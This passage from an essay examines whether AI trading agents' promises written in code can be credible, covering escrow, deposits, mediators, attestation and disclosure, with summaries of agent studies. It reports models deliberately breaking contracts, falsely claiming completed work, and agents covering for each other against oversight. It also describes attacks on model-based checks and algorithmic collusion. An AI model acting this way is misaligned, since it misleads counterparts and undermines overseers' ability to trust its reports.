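| FlashProve and Sable | That particular weights produced an answer | No hardware maker, only the cryptography and the checking software | Prototypes |
| AEGIS | That an agent's actions stayed within a profile | Whoever runs the monitor | Prototype |

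The buyer's operator could therefore attest its payment code today with commercial technology. The two payment functions don't need a model, so the seller wouldn't have to worry about which model is running or how hard it is to prove a model's answer. Attestation can show that the code will pay if it runs, but the program outside it could still empty the account, and the operator could shut down the server after the printer arrives.

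Both problems become smaller if the protected program itself creates the key to the money and never reveals it. Then only the program can spend the 400, and switching off the server doesn't return the money to the buyer. In the game between buyer and seller, the buyer's payoff is 2 whether the server pays or stays off, so the operator no longer gains by defecting. An ordinary bank would give the account's owner other ways to reach the money, so it would have to be held somewhere that accepts only this key. If the server broke, the money could also become permanently inaccessible. The operator could guard against that by keeping a backup copy of the key, but could then use the copy to take the money back.

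## Whether a commitment written in code is credible

If the operator keeps a backup key, a promise not to use it does little for the seller, because the operator would still gain by breaking the promise. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by visibly giving up options. In one of his examples, a house buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and forfeits $5,000 if the house costs more than $16,000. A seller who knows about the bet has reason to believe that asking for more is hopeless. Promises can gain credibility in the same way. Schelling observed that a company benefits from the "right" to be sued, because few people would lend to a company that nobody could sue.

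Code can either remove an option or make it expensive. The operator could destroy the backup key, for example, and would then be unable to take the money back. The house buyer's bet works the second way, because the buyer can still pay more for the house but would lose the bet by doing so.

### Four conditions

A promise that relies on removing options is only as good as the last way out. For a promise written in a scaffold's code, that gives four conditions:

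- No model call can veto the promised act.
- The operator can't change the code before the act is due.
- The agent has the means to perform, such as money that nobody else can spend first.
- Neither the agent nor the operator can avoid or undo the act through another channel.

In the printer deal, the answers depend on which version of the payment code the buyer runs:

| Condition | `settle` | Automatic payment | Automatic payment, attested and holding the only key |
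|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | Fails, one model call decides | Holds once `accept` returns "accepted" | Holds |
| No change in time | Fails | Fails, the operator can edit the files | A change can't return the money to the buyer |
| Means to pay | Unknown, nothing reserves the money | Holds if `set_aside` really reserves it | Holds |
| No other channel | Fails | Fails, the operator can still empty the account | Holds for the money, but redirecting the parcel must also be impossible |

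The two failures that remain once payment is automatic come from the operator. The operator owns both the machine and the bank account, so adding more code to that machine can't prevent them.

The second condition is less demanding than it looks, because the seller is at risk only from when it ships the printer until the money arrives, perhaps five days. The operator can freely rewrite the payment code before accepting an order and after paying for it.

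### Smart contracts and escrow

A *smart contract* is a program stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single operator can switch it off. *Breaking the Secret* (2026), which proposes deposits to discourage robots from colluding, uses such a contract because even the system's manager can't alter it after deployment. But some contracts contain a function that lets an owner replace the code, so a seller should check for one.

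If the buyer locks the 400 in a contract that pays on delivery, the promise meets all four conditions as far as the money is concerned. Like attested code, though, the contract relies on the courier's report that the right box arrived. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes a further risk, front-running, in which whoever sets the order of transactions on a blockchain sees what an agent is about to do and inserts a profitable transaction ahead of it. Front-running hardly matters for a printer at an agreed price, but it would matter for an agent whose public code buys at any price up to 450.

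Protocols for commerce between agents often rely on a third party to check whether the goods are right. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two such protocols, the Agent Commerce Protocol and ERC-8183, a standard proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in March 2026. The buyer locks the money in a contract, the provider submits the work, and an evaluator approves or rejects it. The contract then pays the provider or refunds the buyer. In early 2026, ERC-8183 was a draft with limited use.

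The evaluator can itself be an AI agent, in which case payment again depends on a model call, though the model belongs to neither side. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) assessed 12 systems and standards of this kind in *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*. None fully limited the risk of approving bad work or fully assured an honest provider of a way to get good work accepted. Under both protocols, the provider may have no dependable alternative if the evaluator refuses to decide. An escrow can therefore follow its rules exactly and still pay for scrap or withhold payment for a working printer. A courier's notice with a matching serial number gives the contract less information than a good evaluator would, but it does not depend on a decision that could change.

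Locking the full price also ties up the buyer's money. *Credit Limits beyond Full Collateralization in Decentralized Micropayments* (2026) shows that a buyer can lock less if it would lose future credit by defaulting and it values future deals enough. A buyer's agent that its operator can delete after one purchase doesn't meet these conditions.

### How large a deposit has to be

A deposit works like the house buyer's bet. Suppose each player locks an amount *D* and loses it if someone establishes that the player cheated, which happens with probability *d* when it does cheat. In the buyer and seller's game, cheating gains 1. Against a partner that cooperates, an honest player gets 2 and a cheat gets 3 − *dD* on average. Honesty is at least as good if

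2 ≥ 3 − *dD*, which means *D* ≥ 1/*d*.

If the partner defects, cooperating yields −1 and defecting yields −*dD*, which gives the same condition. The deposit has to be at least 1 if detection is certain, 2 if cheats are caught half the time, and 10 if they are caught one time in ten. A deposit slightly above 1/*d* makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium when both players lock that much.

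A buyer that would save 400 by not paying for a printer, and would be caught half the time, has to lock up a deposit of 800, twice the printer's price, to make its promise to pay credible. If detection is certain, the deposit equals the price, and the buyer might as well put the price in escrow. Deposits are most useful for promises that code can't carry out by itself, such as packing a printer that works.

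The deposit must be larger if the procedure sometimes blames honest players. If an honest player loses its deposit with probability *f*, honesty earns 2 − *fD* on average, and the condition becomes *D* ≥ 1/(*d* − *f*). With *d* at 0.5 and *f* at 0.1, the minimum deposit rises to 2.5, and an honest player loses an average of 0.25 per deal. If the procedure blames honest players as often as it catches cheats, no deposit is large enough.

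The deposit must also grow with the number of open deals. A buyer that backs ten purchases with a single deposit of 2 can cheat on all ten, gain 10 and lose 2. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues warn that penalties work badly when a rare deal offers an unusually large gain, and cite a loss of 20 million dollars from commitments with lopsided payoffs. Evaluators can post bonds too. Sun, Xiong and colleagues derive a similar condition for them, in which the bond multiplied by the number of approvals needed and by the probability of a penalty must exceed the gain from a corrupt verdict.

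### Why a deposit can work with a hidden model

With a deposit, `settle` can still use a hidden model to decide whether to release the money, as long as no model controlled by the buyer can block the code that takes the deposit. The operator loses *dD* on average each time the model wrongly withholds payment, which gives the operator a reason to choose a model that pays.

The deposit gets around the theorem on undetectable deviations, under which secret model swaps reduce the deal to the equilibria of the ordinary game. It changes the ordinary game so that cooperation is its equilibrium. The operator can still swap models without the seller noticing, but the penalty depends on what happened in the deal, which anyone with the bank record can verify without knowing which model was running.

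Penalties don't deter honest mistakes, such as an answer of "Release." with a capital letter. They can compensate for them, though. Suppose the forfeited deposit goes to the seller, and a unit is worth the same to both sides. An honest seller that ships then earns

2*p* + (1 − *p*)(*dD* − 1),

where *p* is the probability that the buyer pays. At *D* = 1/*d* the last term is zero and the seller earns 2*p*, so shipping is never worse than not dealing, however unreliable the buyer's model is. The drawback is that the seller now profits from false complaints.

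In an early experiment with penalties of this sort, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024, *Get It Cooperating*) let GPT-4 agents propose contracts that required anyone who defected to pay the others. The agents could still defect, and ordinary code made the transfers after each round. In ten runs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on mutual cooperation after about one round, and their total reward rose from 20 to 60. In a harder game about harvesting apples without exhausting them, contracts raised rewards by only a third. The agents did worse when they had more freedom to design the terms.

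### Third parties that act for both sides

Two agents can also hand their decisions to a *mediator*, a third party that acts for whoever delegates to it. Its whole plan can be public and very short:

```python
def mediator(delegated):
    if delegated == {"buyer", "seller"}:
        return "cooperate for both"
    return "defect for whoever delegated"
```

If both delegate, each gets 2. If only the buyer delegates, the mediator withholds the buyer's money and the seller gets at most 0. Delegating is therefore an equilibrium, as submitting matching programs is in Tennenholtz's game. The mediator has a practical advantage because neither side has to read the other's scaffold, and both instead read the same few lines of code, which contain no model.

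The fourth condition is harder to meet with a mediator, because a seller that has delegated but still holds the printer can put scrap in the box anyway. The mediator has to control the goods as well as the money, perhaps through a warehouse. It also has to be honest. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues note that a mediator can profit from bribes if no single agent can prove that it cheated. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that several agents could build a verifier together so that none could secretly bias it, but describes this as likely to be expensive.

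Without a mediator, the agents can write down the division of work in a form that a program checks and carries out. In *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), two agents in Minecraft each know something the other needs. For instance, one sees an order for a crafting table, and the other knows which of them is supposed to build it. An agent proposes steps for itself and its partner, and a commitment exists only after fixed rules confirm that the two agents' steps fit together. The sender must then deliver the materials. The partner must do the rest of the work, but only after the game's inventory shows that the materials have arrived, which is the same structure as payment on confirmed delivery.

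The compact format let models reach agreement in less time or with fewer output tokens. Small trained models completed all 128 groups of test tasks with both the compact format and free-form text, but the median time to reach a commitment was 2.3 seconds with the compact format and 7.1 seconds with free-form text. A larger DeepSeek model succeeded in all 768 trials with the compact format and in 766 with dialogue, but dialogue took 2.8 times as many output tokens.

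In one set of runs, 2,198 tasks failed after the agents had formed a commitment, and in 2,181 of those the agents had carried out the assignment they committed to, but it was the wrong one. The two agents were also teammates with nothing to gain by breaking a commitment. GenCoord therefore shows that agents can state and execute conditional duties in code, but leaves open whether they would honour them when they could gain by cheating.

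### Comparing devices across four dilemmas

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, did give their agents a reason to cheat. Six language models, each told to maximise its own points, played four games in every combination:

- the Prisoner's Dilemma
- a three-player public goods game, in which each player can live off the others' contributions
- a trust game, in which one player invests and the other decides whether to share the return
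- the traveller's dilemma, in which two players name prices and the lower one earns a bonus

The researchers then changed the rules around the games. Players could meet the same partner repeatedly, see a new partner's record, delegate to a mediator, or sign a contract that moved points between them depending on their actions. When the rules allowed a mediator or a contract, every model proposed one, all the models voted, and the winning proposal took effect. The whole experiment covered more than 50,000 decisions.

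On the scale below, 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which models that score well become more common.

| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Record of the partner and its past partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Record of the partner only | 0.32 | not calculated |
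| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, cooperation can be an equilibrium under repeated play, the longer record of past behaviour, mediators or contracts. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't determine which one the players will reach. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that contracts and mediators did better because they are easier to understand. A contract states the new payoffs outright, whereas players have to interpret a record, and the longer record produced less cooperation than the shorter one. Tewolde cautions that the study compared particular versions of each arrangement and that presenting reputations differently might work better.

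A binding contract can still favour one side. With an equal mix of models, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged a payoff of 1.14 under contracts, more than it would get from full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56.

The game enforced every contract and every mediator's plan, so all four conditions held by construction. As evidence about promises in code, CoopEval shows that self-interested models will mostly accept and use a binding device if somebody supplies one.

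### Promises in words

Much less happens automatically when a contract is only text. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had language models act as customer or supplier under an 11-week catering contract that nothing enforced, with payments and deliveries in alternate weeks. To study how models keep agreements separately from how they negotiate them, the researchers supplied 180 ready-made contracts and programmed partners, and ran 4,860 games. The partner most relevant here kept its side of the contract as long as the model did.

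Against that partner, the three models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate, 90%, when it played the customer. It typically accepted all the goods and withheld the last payment, which is what the seller of the printer fears. This raised its average payoff to 366, compared with 344 for a customer that complied. Claude Opus 5 as supplier broke the contract in 42% of games. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classified 94% of customers' breaches as deliberate, and breaches were about as common when contracts were easy to fulfil.

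The models were instructed only to maximise their payoff, so these rates don't describe how the same models behave for an operator who wants them to deal fairly. Forbidding them to break contracts first, or telling them that they would meet the partner again, reduced breaches to between 3% and 13% of games. But payoffs also fell, which gives a selfish operator a reason to leave such instructions out. A binding rule that locked the customer's final instalment at the start would do more than any instruction to prevent the missing last payment, because the customer could not withhold it.

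Making a contract binding also makes its mistakes binding. When the models negotiated their own terms, 15% of the contracts left at least one side worse off than no deal. The models rarely agreed on what should happen if prices rose or goods spoiled unless the researchers prompted them to. The parties to a contract written in words could still agree to depart from bad terms, but code that pays on schedule would carry those terms out.

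An agent may promise something that nothing in its tools or set-up can carry out, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that runs only when someone writes to it. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) study such promises in *Empty Commitments*. They gave models 293 requests for later action. One set-up had no tools, and the others added a scheduler, a memory or a way to hand work to people. With no tools and no information about what the agent could do later, four small open models failed in 45.9% of responses. In 37.2% they promised something they couldn't do, and in 8.7% they claimed to have done something they hadn't. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4%, and its rate was low mostly because it declined or asked a question instead. It also judged the responses, including its own, and tended to count too many failures. Removing all the likely false alarms still leaves a failure rate of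 at least 31.5% for the small models.

When the small models had a scheduler, they still failed to call it for 7.6% of the promises that needed it, even after Tang and colleagues excluded replies that were really questions. Telling the models plainly what their set-up could do nearly halved failures when they had no tool, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Having the model rewrite replies that a checker flagged removed more failures, but couldn't make the model call the tool.

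A counterpart can use the same test if the operator publishes the tool list. Suppose the open loop `run`, whose tools are searching, writing and paying, tells a seller "We will pay you on Friday". The loop ends after at most 40 steps, and nothing in the listing starts it again on Friday, so the seller can tell that the agent has no way to keep the promise. A buyer with `on_courier_notice` does have a way to keep the promise "We will pay you on delivery", because the courier's system starts that function even if the agent's loop has ended. A counterpart can therefore use the tool list to identify many promises that an agent has no way of keeping, but not to confirm that it will keep the others.

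### Threats and races to commit

The four conditions also apply to threats. A buyer's agent could contain a line that posts a damaging review of any seller who refuses a 20% discount. If no model can block that line and the operator can't remove it in time, the threat is as credible as the promise to pay. Deposits can also bind parties to a harmful agreement. *Too Late to Slash* (2026) describes a contract that uses them to coordinate an attack on a blockchain.

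*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) raises the more general objection that agents have a reason to commit early, before they have learned or thought enough. An agent that cares only about consequences gives in to a commitment the other side has already made, because resisting would leave it worse off, so whoever commits first can set the terms. If two agents commit at the same time to incompatible demands, both lose.

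The buyer and seller's game already allows this. Suppose the buyer's operator is the first to lock in a program that pays with probability 0.34 if the seller's program always ships the goods, and never pays otherwise. Shipping earns the seller 3 × 0.34 − 1 = 0.02 on average, and the alternatives earn at most 0. A seller that maximises its payoff therefore ships, and the buyer averages 2.66. But if the seller's operator has meanwhile locked in the mirror image of that program, neither program meets the other's condition, so both defect and get 0 instead of 2 each. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues cite experiments in which an agent learned to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the gains from cooperating.

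One reply is that serious threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that AI systems can make drastic commitments just by changing their code, and may have less reason to worry about their reputations. Kokotajlo also grants that in most ordinary situations the stakes are low enough that reputation matters more. This applies to a company that buys printers every month, but may not apply to an agent created for a single purchase.

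*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* replies more specifically that checking a commitment takes effort from the other side. A seller has a reason to check a promise of payment, but no reason to help a blackmailer prove that a threat is real. This should favour cooperative commitments in general, but the post makes an exception for simple automatic devices, which work well for threats and badly for complicated trades. Published code weakens the argument further, because a language model can read a one-line threat in seconds. The seller could still adopt a rule of not reading the code, but it would then miss the promises as well.

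Attempts to stop the race itself have run into problems. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argued that an agent could avoid being pushed around by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. Conditional commitments don't clearly help either. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, considers two AIs that each demand 60% of a resource. Each could promise to back down if the other had made the same demand. But an AI might expect its rival to exploit that promise by demanding more, and so keep its demand unconditional.

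The group's own research agenda, published in April 2026, focuses on *safe Pareto improvements*, changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever demands they would have made. The agents make conflict less damaging but bargain as if it were just as damaging as before. Suppose the buyer and the seller have each locked a deposit that a contract destroys if they can't agree on a price. They could add a clause that returns both deposits if the negotiation fails, and still make the same demands. The clause never makes either side worse off if the demands stay the same. But an agent that knows it will get its deposit back has less to lose from asking for more, and the group considers it an open question what a counterpart should require before agreeing to such a clause.

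## What an agent gives away by publishing its code

A buyer with sound payment code may still not want to show it. A seller that reads the code to check whether it will be paid also sees the line `LIMIT = 500` and learns the most it can charge. Other readers may want to get around the checks or copy the design.

### Price limits and concession rules

Suppose a printer is worth 500 to the buyer, and the seller would accept anything above 300. If neither knows the other's figure, they might settle at 400, and each would gain 100. A seller that has read the buyer's limit in the published code can ask for 499 and refuse to go lower. If the buyer's agent accepts any price up to its limit, the buyer's gain falls from 100 to 1.

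A published rule for making concessions is just as easy to exploit:

```python
def next_bid(round):
    return min(LIMIT, 300 + 40 * round)
```

Starting in round 0, the buyer bids 300, 340, 380, 420, 460 and 500. A seller that can't see the buyer's rule might take 380 for fear that the buyer will walk away, but one that can see it waits for the bid of 500, as long as each round of waiting costs it less than 40.

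Publishing what the printer is worth to the buyer, 500 here, hurts the buyer, but publishing a binding limit below that value can help, as it did for Schelling's house buyer. Suppose the seller's minimum is equally likely to be anywhere from 250 to 450. If the buyer commits to a public limit *L*, the seller asks for *L* or doesn't sell, so the buyer gains (500 − *L*)(*L* − 250)/200 on average. The best limit is 375, which earns the buyer 78, compared with 75 from splitting the difference behind hidden limits. The buyer does slightly better by publishing, but 37.5% of the sales that would have benefited both sides no longer happen.

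Language models have been surprisingly bad at using knowledge of the other side's limit. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had models haggle over groceries for up to six rounds, with the same model playing both sides. In one condition, the seller knew the buyer's limit, while the buyer knew only a range for the seller's. With all five models, the buyer got between 58% and 70% of the gain, although in theory the informed seller should take most of it. The same split would put the printer's price at roughly 360 to 383.

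Agents that didn't know the other side's limit opened with offers beyond it in about two thirds of trials, which worked like a commitment to a tough position. Informed agents opened more softly and conceded more. This softness isn't reliable, though. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit as an informed seller, prices rose by 35% of the available gain with one training method and 47% with another. With the second method, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average.

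Keeping the limit out of the code doesn't fully protect it either, because a careless series of bids can reveal much of what the operator left out. The negotiation benchmark *TERMS-Bench* (2026), for example, instructs its agents to infer the other side's hidden characteristics from its offers and wording.

### Attacks on published checks

A fraudster who reads `settle` learns that the limit would block one order of 900 but not two orders of 450 from the same seller. A dishonest seller can also use the published prompt to run a replica of the buyer's agent, try thousands of messages until the model answers "release", and send the buyer only the message that worked.

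Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured what a defender loses by revealing whether its image classifier is defended against manipulated images. The attacker alters images too slightly for a person to notice, to try to make the classifier mislabel them. It has no access to the classifier, so it prepares the images on a stand-in model, which can also be defended or undefended. The researchers tried nine attack methods across 181 models and two image collections. On average, attacks worked better when the stand-in and the classifier were both defended or both undefended.

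For one method on the ImageNet collection, the classifier mislabelled these percentages of images:

| | Target undefended | Target defended |
|---|---|---|
| **Stand-in undefended** | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| **Stand-in defended** | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the defender hides its choice, the two sides in effect choose at the same time. The defender does best by leaving the classifier undefended 21.5% of the time, so that the attacker cannot predict whether the defence is in use, and the error rate is 36.07%. If the attacker can see the choice, the defender does best by always using the defence. The attacker then chooses the attack suited to that defence, and the error rate rises by 0.34 points to 36.41%.

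Visibility hurt the defender in 11 of the 18 combinations of method and collection, by 0.02 to 1.04 points, and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose its method, visibility hurt the defender by 0.18 points on ImageNet and made no difference on the other collection. These losses are small compared with the benefit of the defence. In the table, a classifier known to be undefended would mislabel 58% of the images.

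The comparison could never have favoured openness, because only the hidden defender may randomise. But in a game where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, a player can announce its best random strategy without doing any worse, provided that each draw stays secret. The defender could therefore safely publish the figure of 21.5%. Similarly, a buyer could publish a rule that it inspects one delivery in five, as long as no seller can predict which one.

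The direction of the result probably carries over to scaffolds, but the size doesn't. The attacker in these experiments learned only whether a defence existed, whereas a published scaffold reveals every prompt and threshold, and Fenaux and colleagues note that attacks become more effective the more an attacker knows. But ordinary code is much less sensitive than a classifier to small changes in its input, so a seller can't disguise a price of 620 as 500 by changing it slightly. Checks that rely on a model are most at risk, including the public guardrails discussed earlier. The game also leaves out the main reason to publish, which is that a buyer gains a sale when a seller trusts it. The defender of a classifier gets no such benefit when an attacker understands how it works.

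### Copying

The leak of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows why companies fear competitors seeing their code. On 31 March 2026, an update accidentally included a file that exposed more than 500,000 lines of its source. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), competitors could see the product's architecture, unreleased features and internal data on model performance. VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* put the product's annualised revenue at 2.5 billion dollars and called the code a blueprint for rivals. Anthropic said the leak exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. According to IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* (2026), the company tried to take the code down, but copies stayed online and people rushed to replicate the tool.

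An operator can't take back published code, which is a good reason for caution. But the leak didn't include the model, which usually matters more to an agent's ability than the scaffold. OpenAI also publishes the source of its competing product, Codex. A rival would gain little from the 15 or so lines that pay a seller on delivery. Most of what is worth copying is in the parts that search, plan and negotiate, and the seller has much less need to read those.

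### What secrecy costs

An agent can also lose sellers' trust by keeping its code secret. If buyers can prove how their agents pay, those with reliable payment code have a reason to publish it. The agents whose code stays secret are then less reliable on average, so sellers trust them less, and the buyers with the most reliable of these agents have a reason to publish too. Economists call this *unraveling*. Under some conditions it continues until everyone has disclosed, because sellers take secrecy as a sign of unreliable code.

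Outside readers can also find mistakes that the operator missed. Garby and colleagues could identify the faulty labels in CaMeL, the security design discussed earlier, because they could read its interpreter. Attackers can look for the same mistakes, so the benefit depends on whether someone reports a mistake before an attacker exploits it.

Unraveling can stop when a proof of good behaviour also reveals a weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example about war. One country offers to divide a territory without knowing whether the other has a strong army. The second country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two sites is its weak point, and the first country could then attack it. The second country therefore refuses inspection even when it is strong. If the first country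 thinks strength unlikely enough, it offers too little and they fight. A buyer is in a similar position if the file that proves it will pay also contains its price limit.

### Public rules with private values

The buyer can avoid this problem by separating the two. In the function `accept`, only the first test has to change, so that it takes the limit from a private file:

```python
    if order.price > private.limit or not set_aside(order.price):
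        return "refuse"
```

The seller doesn't need to know the limit, because the promise to pay takes effect only after the function returns "accepted". With the earlier figures, a buyer that publishes nothing may get no deal and gain 0. If it publishes everything, it buys the printer for 499 and gains 1. If it publishes the rule but hides the limit, it can gain 100.

A private value on the payment path would be much more dangerous for the seller. If `on_courier_notice` skipped any seller on a private blocklist, the operator could cancel a payment by adding a name, without changing the public code. As with a hidden model, the guarantee has to hold for every value the private file could contain.

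The operator also has to keep the public function from revealing the private value. If sellers could call `accept` directly, one could ask for 600, then 590, and so on until the function accepted at 500, the buyer's limit. The buyer's agent should therefore negotiate first and call `accept` only with a price it wants.

A model that negotiates may need to know the price limit and may disclose it in a message. To address this problem in procurement agents, *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends checking outgoing messages against policies. These can depend on who will receive the message, whether it contains restricted information such as a price limit, and whether it makes a binding commitment. Such a check could catch the sentence "we can go up to 500", but probably not a pattern of bids that points to the same number.

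What an agent reveals also depends on where its code runs. Allen and colleagues note that blockchains don't keep data confidential by themselves, whereas a trusted execution environment can hide a program, its inputs or its output. A smart contract that holds the payment should therefore contain the agreed price, not the buyer's limit.

### Auditing private code

Sometimes the seller has a legitimate question about the private part, such as whether any tool can redirect the parcel. Both sides could let an auditor examine the whole scaffold inside a protected environment:

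1. The buyer's operator loads the scaffold, and the seller loads a checking program that both sides have read.
2. The checker answers one agreed question, such as "Can anything in this code stop a payment after `accept` has returned 'accepted'?"
3. The environment releases the answer and a hash of the scaffold, then deletes everything else.
4. Before shipping, the seller uses remote attestation to check that a scaffold with the same hash is running.

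DiGiovanni and Clifton sketch a similar arrangement, in which copies of two agents read each other's full code inside a secure box. The box deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on something the other side has refused to disclose.

The seller can find any whole-number limit up to 1,024 with ten yes-or-no questions, so the buyer must control which questions the checker may answer. The hash can also reveal the limit, because a seller that knows everything else in the file can compute the hash for every plausible limit and see which one matches. A long random string in the file prevents this. If the checker is a language model, it can misread the code, and text hidden in the private scaffold could manipulate it without any outsider noticing.

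*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) analyses the economics of such an environment for an inventor and an investor. Suppose an idea is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it. If the inventor explains the idea, the investor can use it without paying, so the inventor stays silent and earns 40. In the protected environment, the inventor's agent can explain everything to the investor's agent, because the environment deletes the conversation unless the agents reach a deal. The inventor and investor split the extra 60 evenly, so the investor pays 70 and gains 30.

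A reader can't give back a proprietary scaffold either, so the same reasoning applies. Stephenson and colleagues add two conditions. The secret must not be worth so much that breaking into the hardware would be profitable despite the risk of a penalty, and the investor's agent needs a spending cap in case it makes a mistake.

The agents also have to use the protection sensibly. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten models answer an investor's questions about inventions, and scored how much they revealed on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the models were told in the prompt that the environment was unprotected, and 0.45 when they were told it was protected. A successful attestation raised the average only slightly, to 0.47, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed far more after one and GPT-4o revealed far less. A failed attestation reduced the average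 to 0.09. The attestations were simulated, but a model inside a real environment would also have to rely on the information in its context. An operator can avoid this reliance by using ordinary code to check the attestation and control what the agent releases.

### Disclosure on condition

A buyer might be willing to reveal its limit if the seller revealed its minimum too. DiGiovanni and Clifton model this with *devices*, which are commitments that can depend on the other players' devices. Each player has private information, called its *type*. Its device decides whom to tell the type and which action to take. With two players, the device that supports cooperation works as follows:

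- If the other player has submitted the agreed device, reveal the type and carry out the agreed plan.
- Otherwise, reveal nothing and play the action that punishes the other player most.

They prove that the equilibrium payoffs in this game are exactly those that are feasible and *interim individually rational*. The second condition means that each player, knowing only its own type, expects at least as much as it could get if the others punished it and withheld their information. The set includes every efficient outcome, meaning one in which no player could do better without another doing worse.

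In the printer deal, the devices could reveal the limits of 500 and 300 and set the price at 400. If the seller could lie, it would claim a minimum of 450 and get 475. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that when buyers and sellers can misstate their values, in general no voluntary arrangement guarantees that every worthwhile trade happens. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this obstacle by assuming that a player can stay silent but cannot disclose a false type. They also assume that the players start with the same beliefs about which types are likely, can coordinate through a trusted random signal, and can bind themselves to devices that respond to one another. They acknowledge that current institutions and AI systems don't have these abilities.

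The assumption about lying is a poor fit for a price limit, because the operator could write 420 in the private file while being willing to pay 500. The disclosure would then report the agent's limit accurately but mislead the other side about the owner's. Verification works better for facts with an outside record, such as a bank balance or a signed offer from another seller.

The devices recognise only exact copies, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a version for programs, based on the simulation method discussed earlier. Each program checks whether the other would disclose and cooperate, and with a small probability ε it does both without waiting for the other. If ε is 1%, a player can gain at most about 2% of the game's highest payoff by deviating. But a program cannot take back a secret once it is revealed, so the risk accumulates over repeated encounters. A program with a 1% chance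 of revealing its secret to a hostile partner has a 63% chance of leaking it at least once in 100 such encounters.

### Cooperation at someone else's expense

Readable code can also help agents cooperate when people need them not to. Suppose the buyer's company has a second agent that checks the purchasing agent's work, and each can report the other's mistakes. If each gains by reporting, but both do better if neither reports than if both do, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and mutual cooperation means covering for each other. Duclaux and colleagues worry about this because some AI safety methods depend on agents challenging one another, as in debate, where two models argue opposing sides. They cite reports on the 2026 incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others.

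Duclaux and colleagues found that more transparency generally brought more cooperation in their experiments, so they suggest that designers control what agents can learn about each other. The company could let the checking agent read the purchasing agent's code but not the reverse. That would make it harder for the purchasing agent to verify that the checking agent would stay silent in return.

Publishing code can also hurt customers. *Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022) models two sellers, each of which chooses a program that sets its price in response to the other's. Suppose the first always charges a low price. The second can choose a program that matches whatever the first charges. When the first next revises its program, it does best to start high and match as well, so both prices stay high. With two possible prices and standard assumptions about profits, this monopoly price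 is the only equilibrium outcome. The sellers never communicate, and they learn each other's programs by trying different prices, which they wouldn't need to do if the programs were published. The paper also cites evidence from German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two stations rose only if both adopted pricing algorithms.

Keeping the programs secret wouldn't necessarily prevent this. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) describes how prices can end up above the competitive level even when firms don't learn each other's strategies. Secrecy also makes it harder for a regulator to investigate. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) discusses having regulators inspect the source code, but notes that this reveals little about how an algorithm behaves if it is based on a deep neural network. A regulator would also need the model and records of its decisions, which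 it could demand without showing them to competitors.

Publishing the buyer's rule for paying on delivery therefore protects the seller of the printer, but publishing a bidding rule could hurt the seller. Two companies that want the same printer could each publish a program that bids 300 as long as the other does, and the seller would never get an offer of 400.
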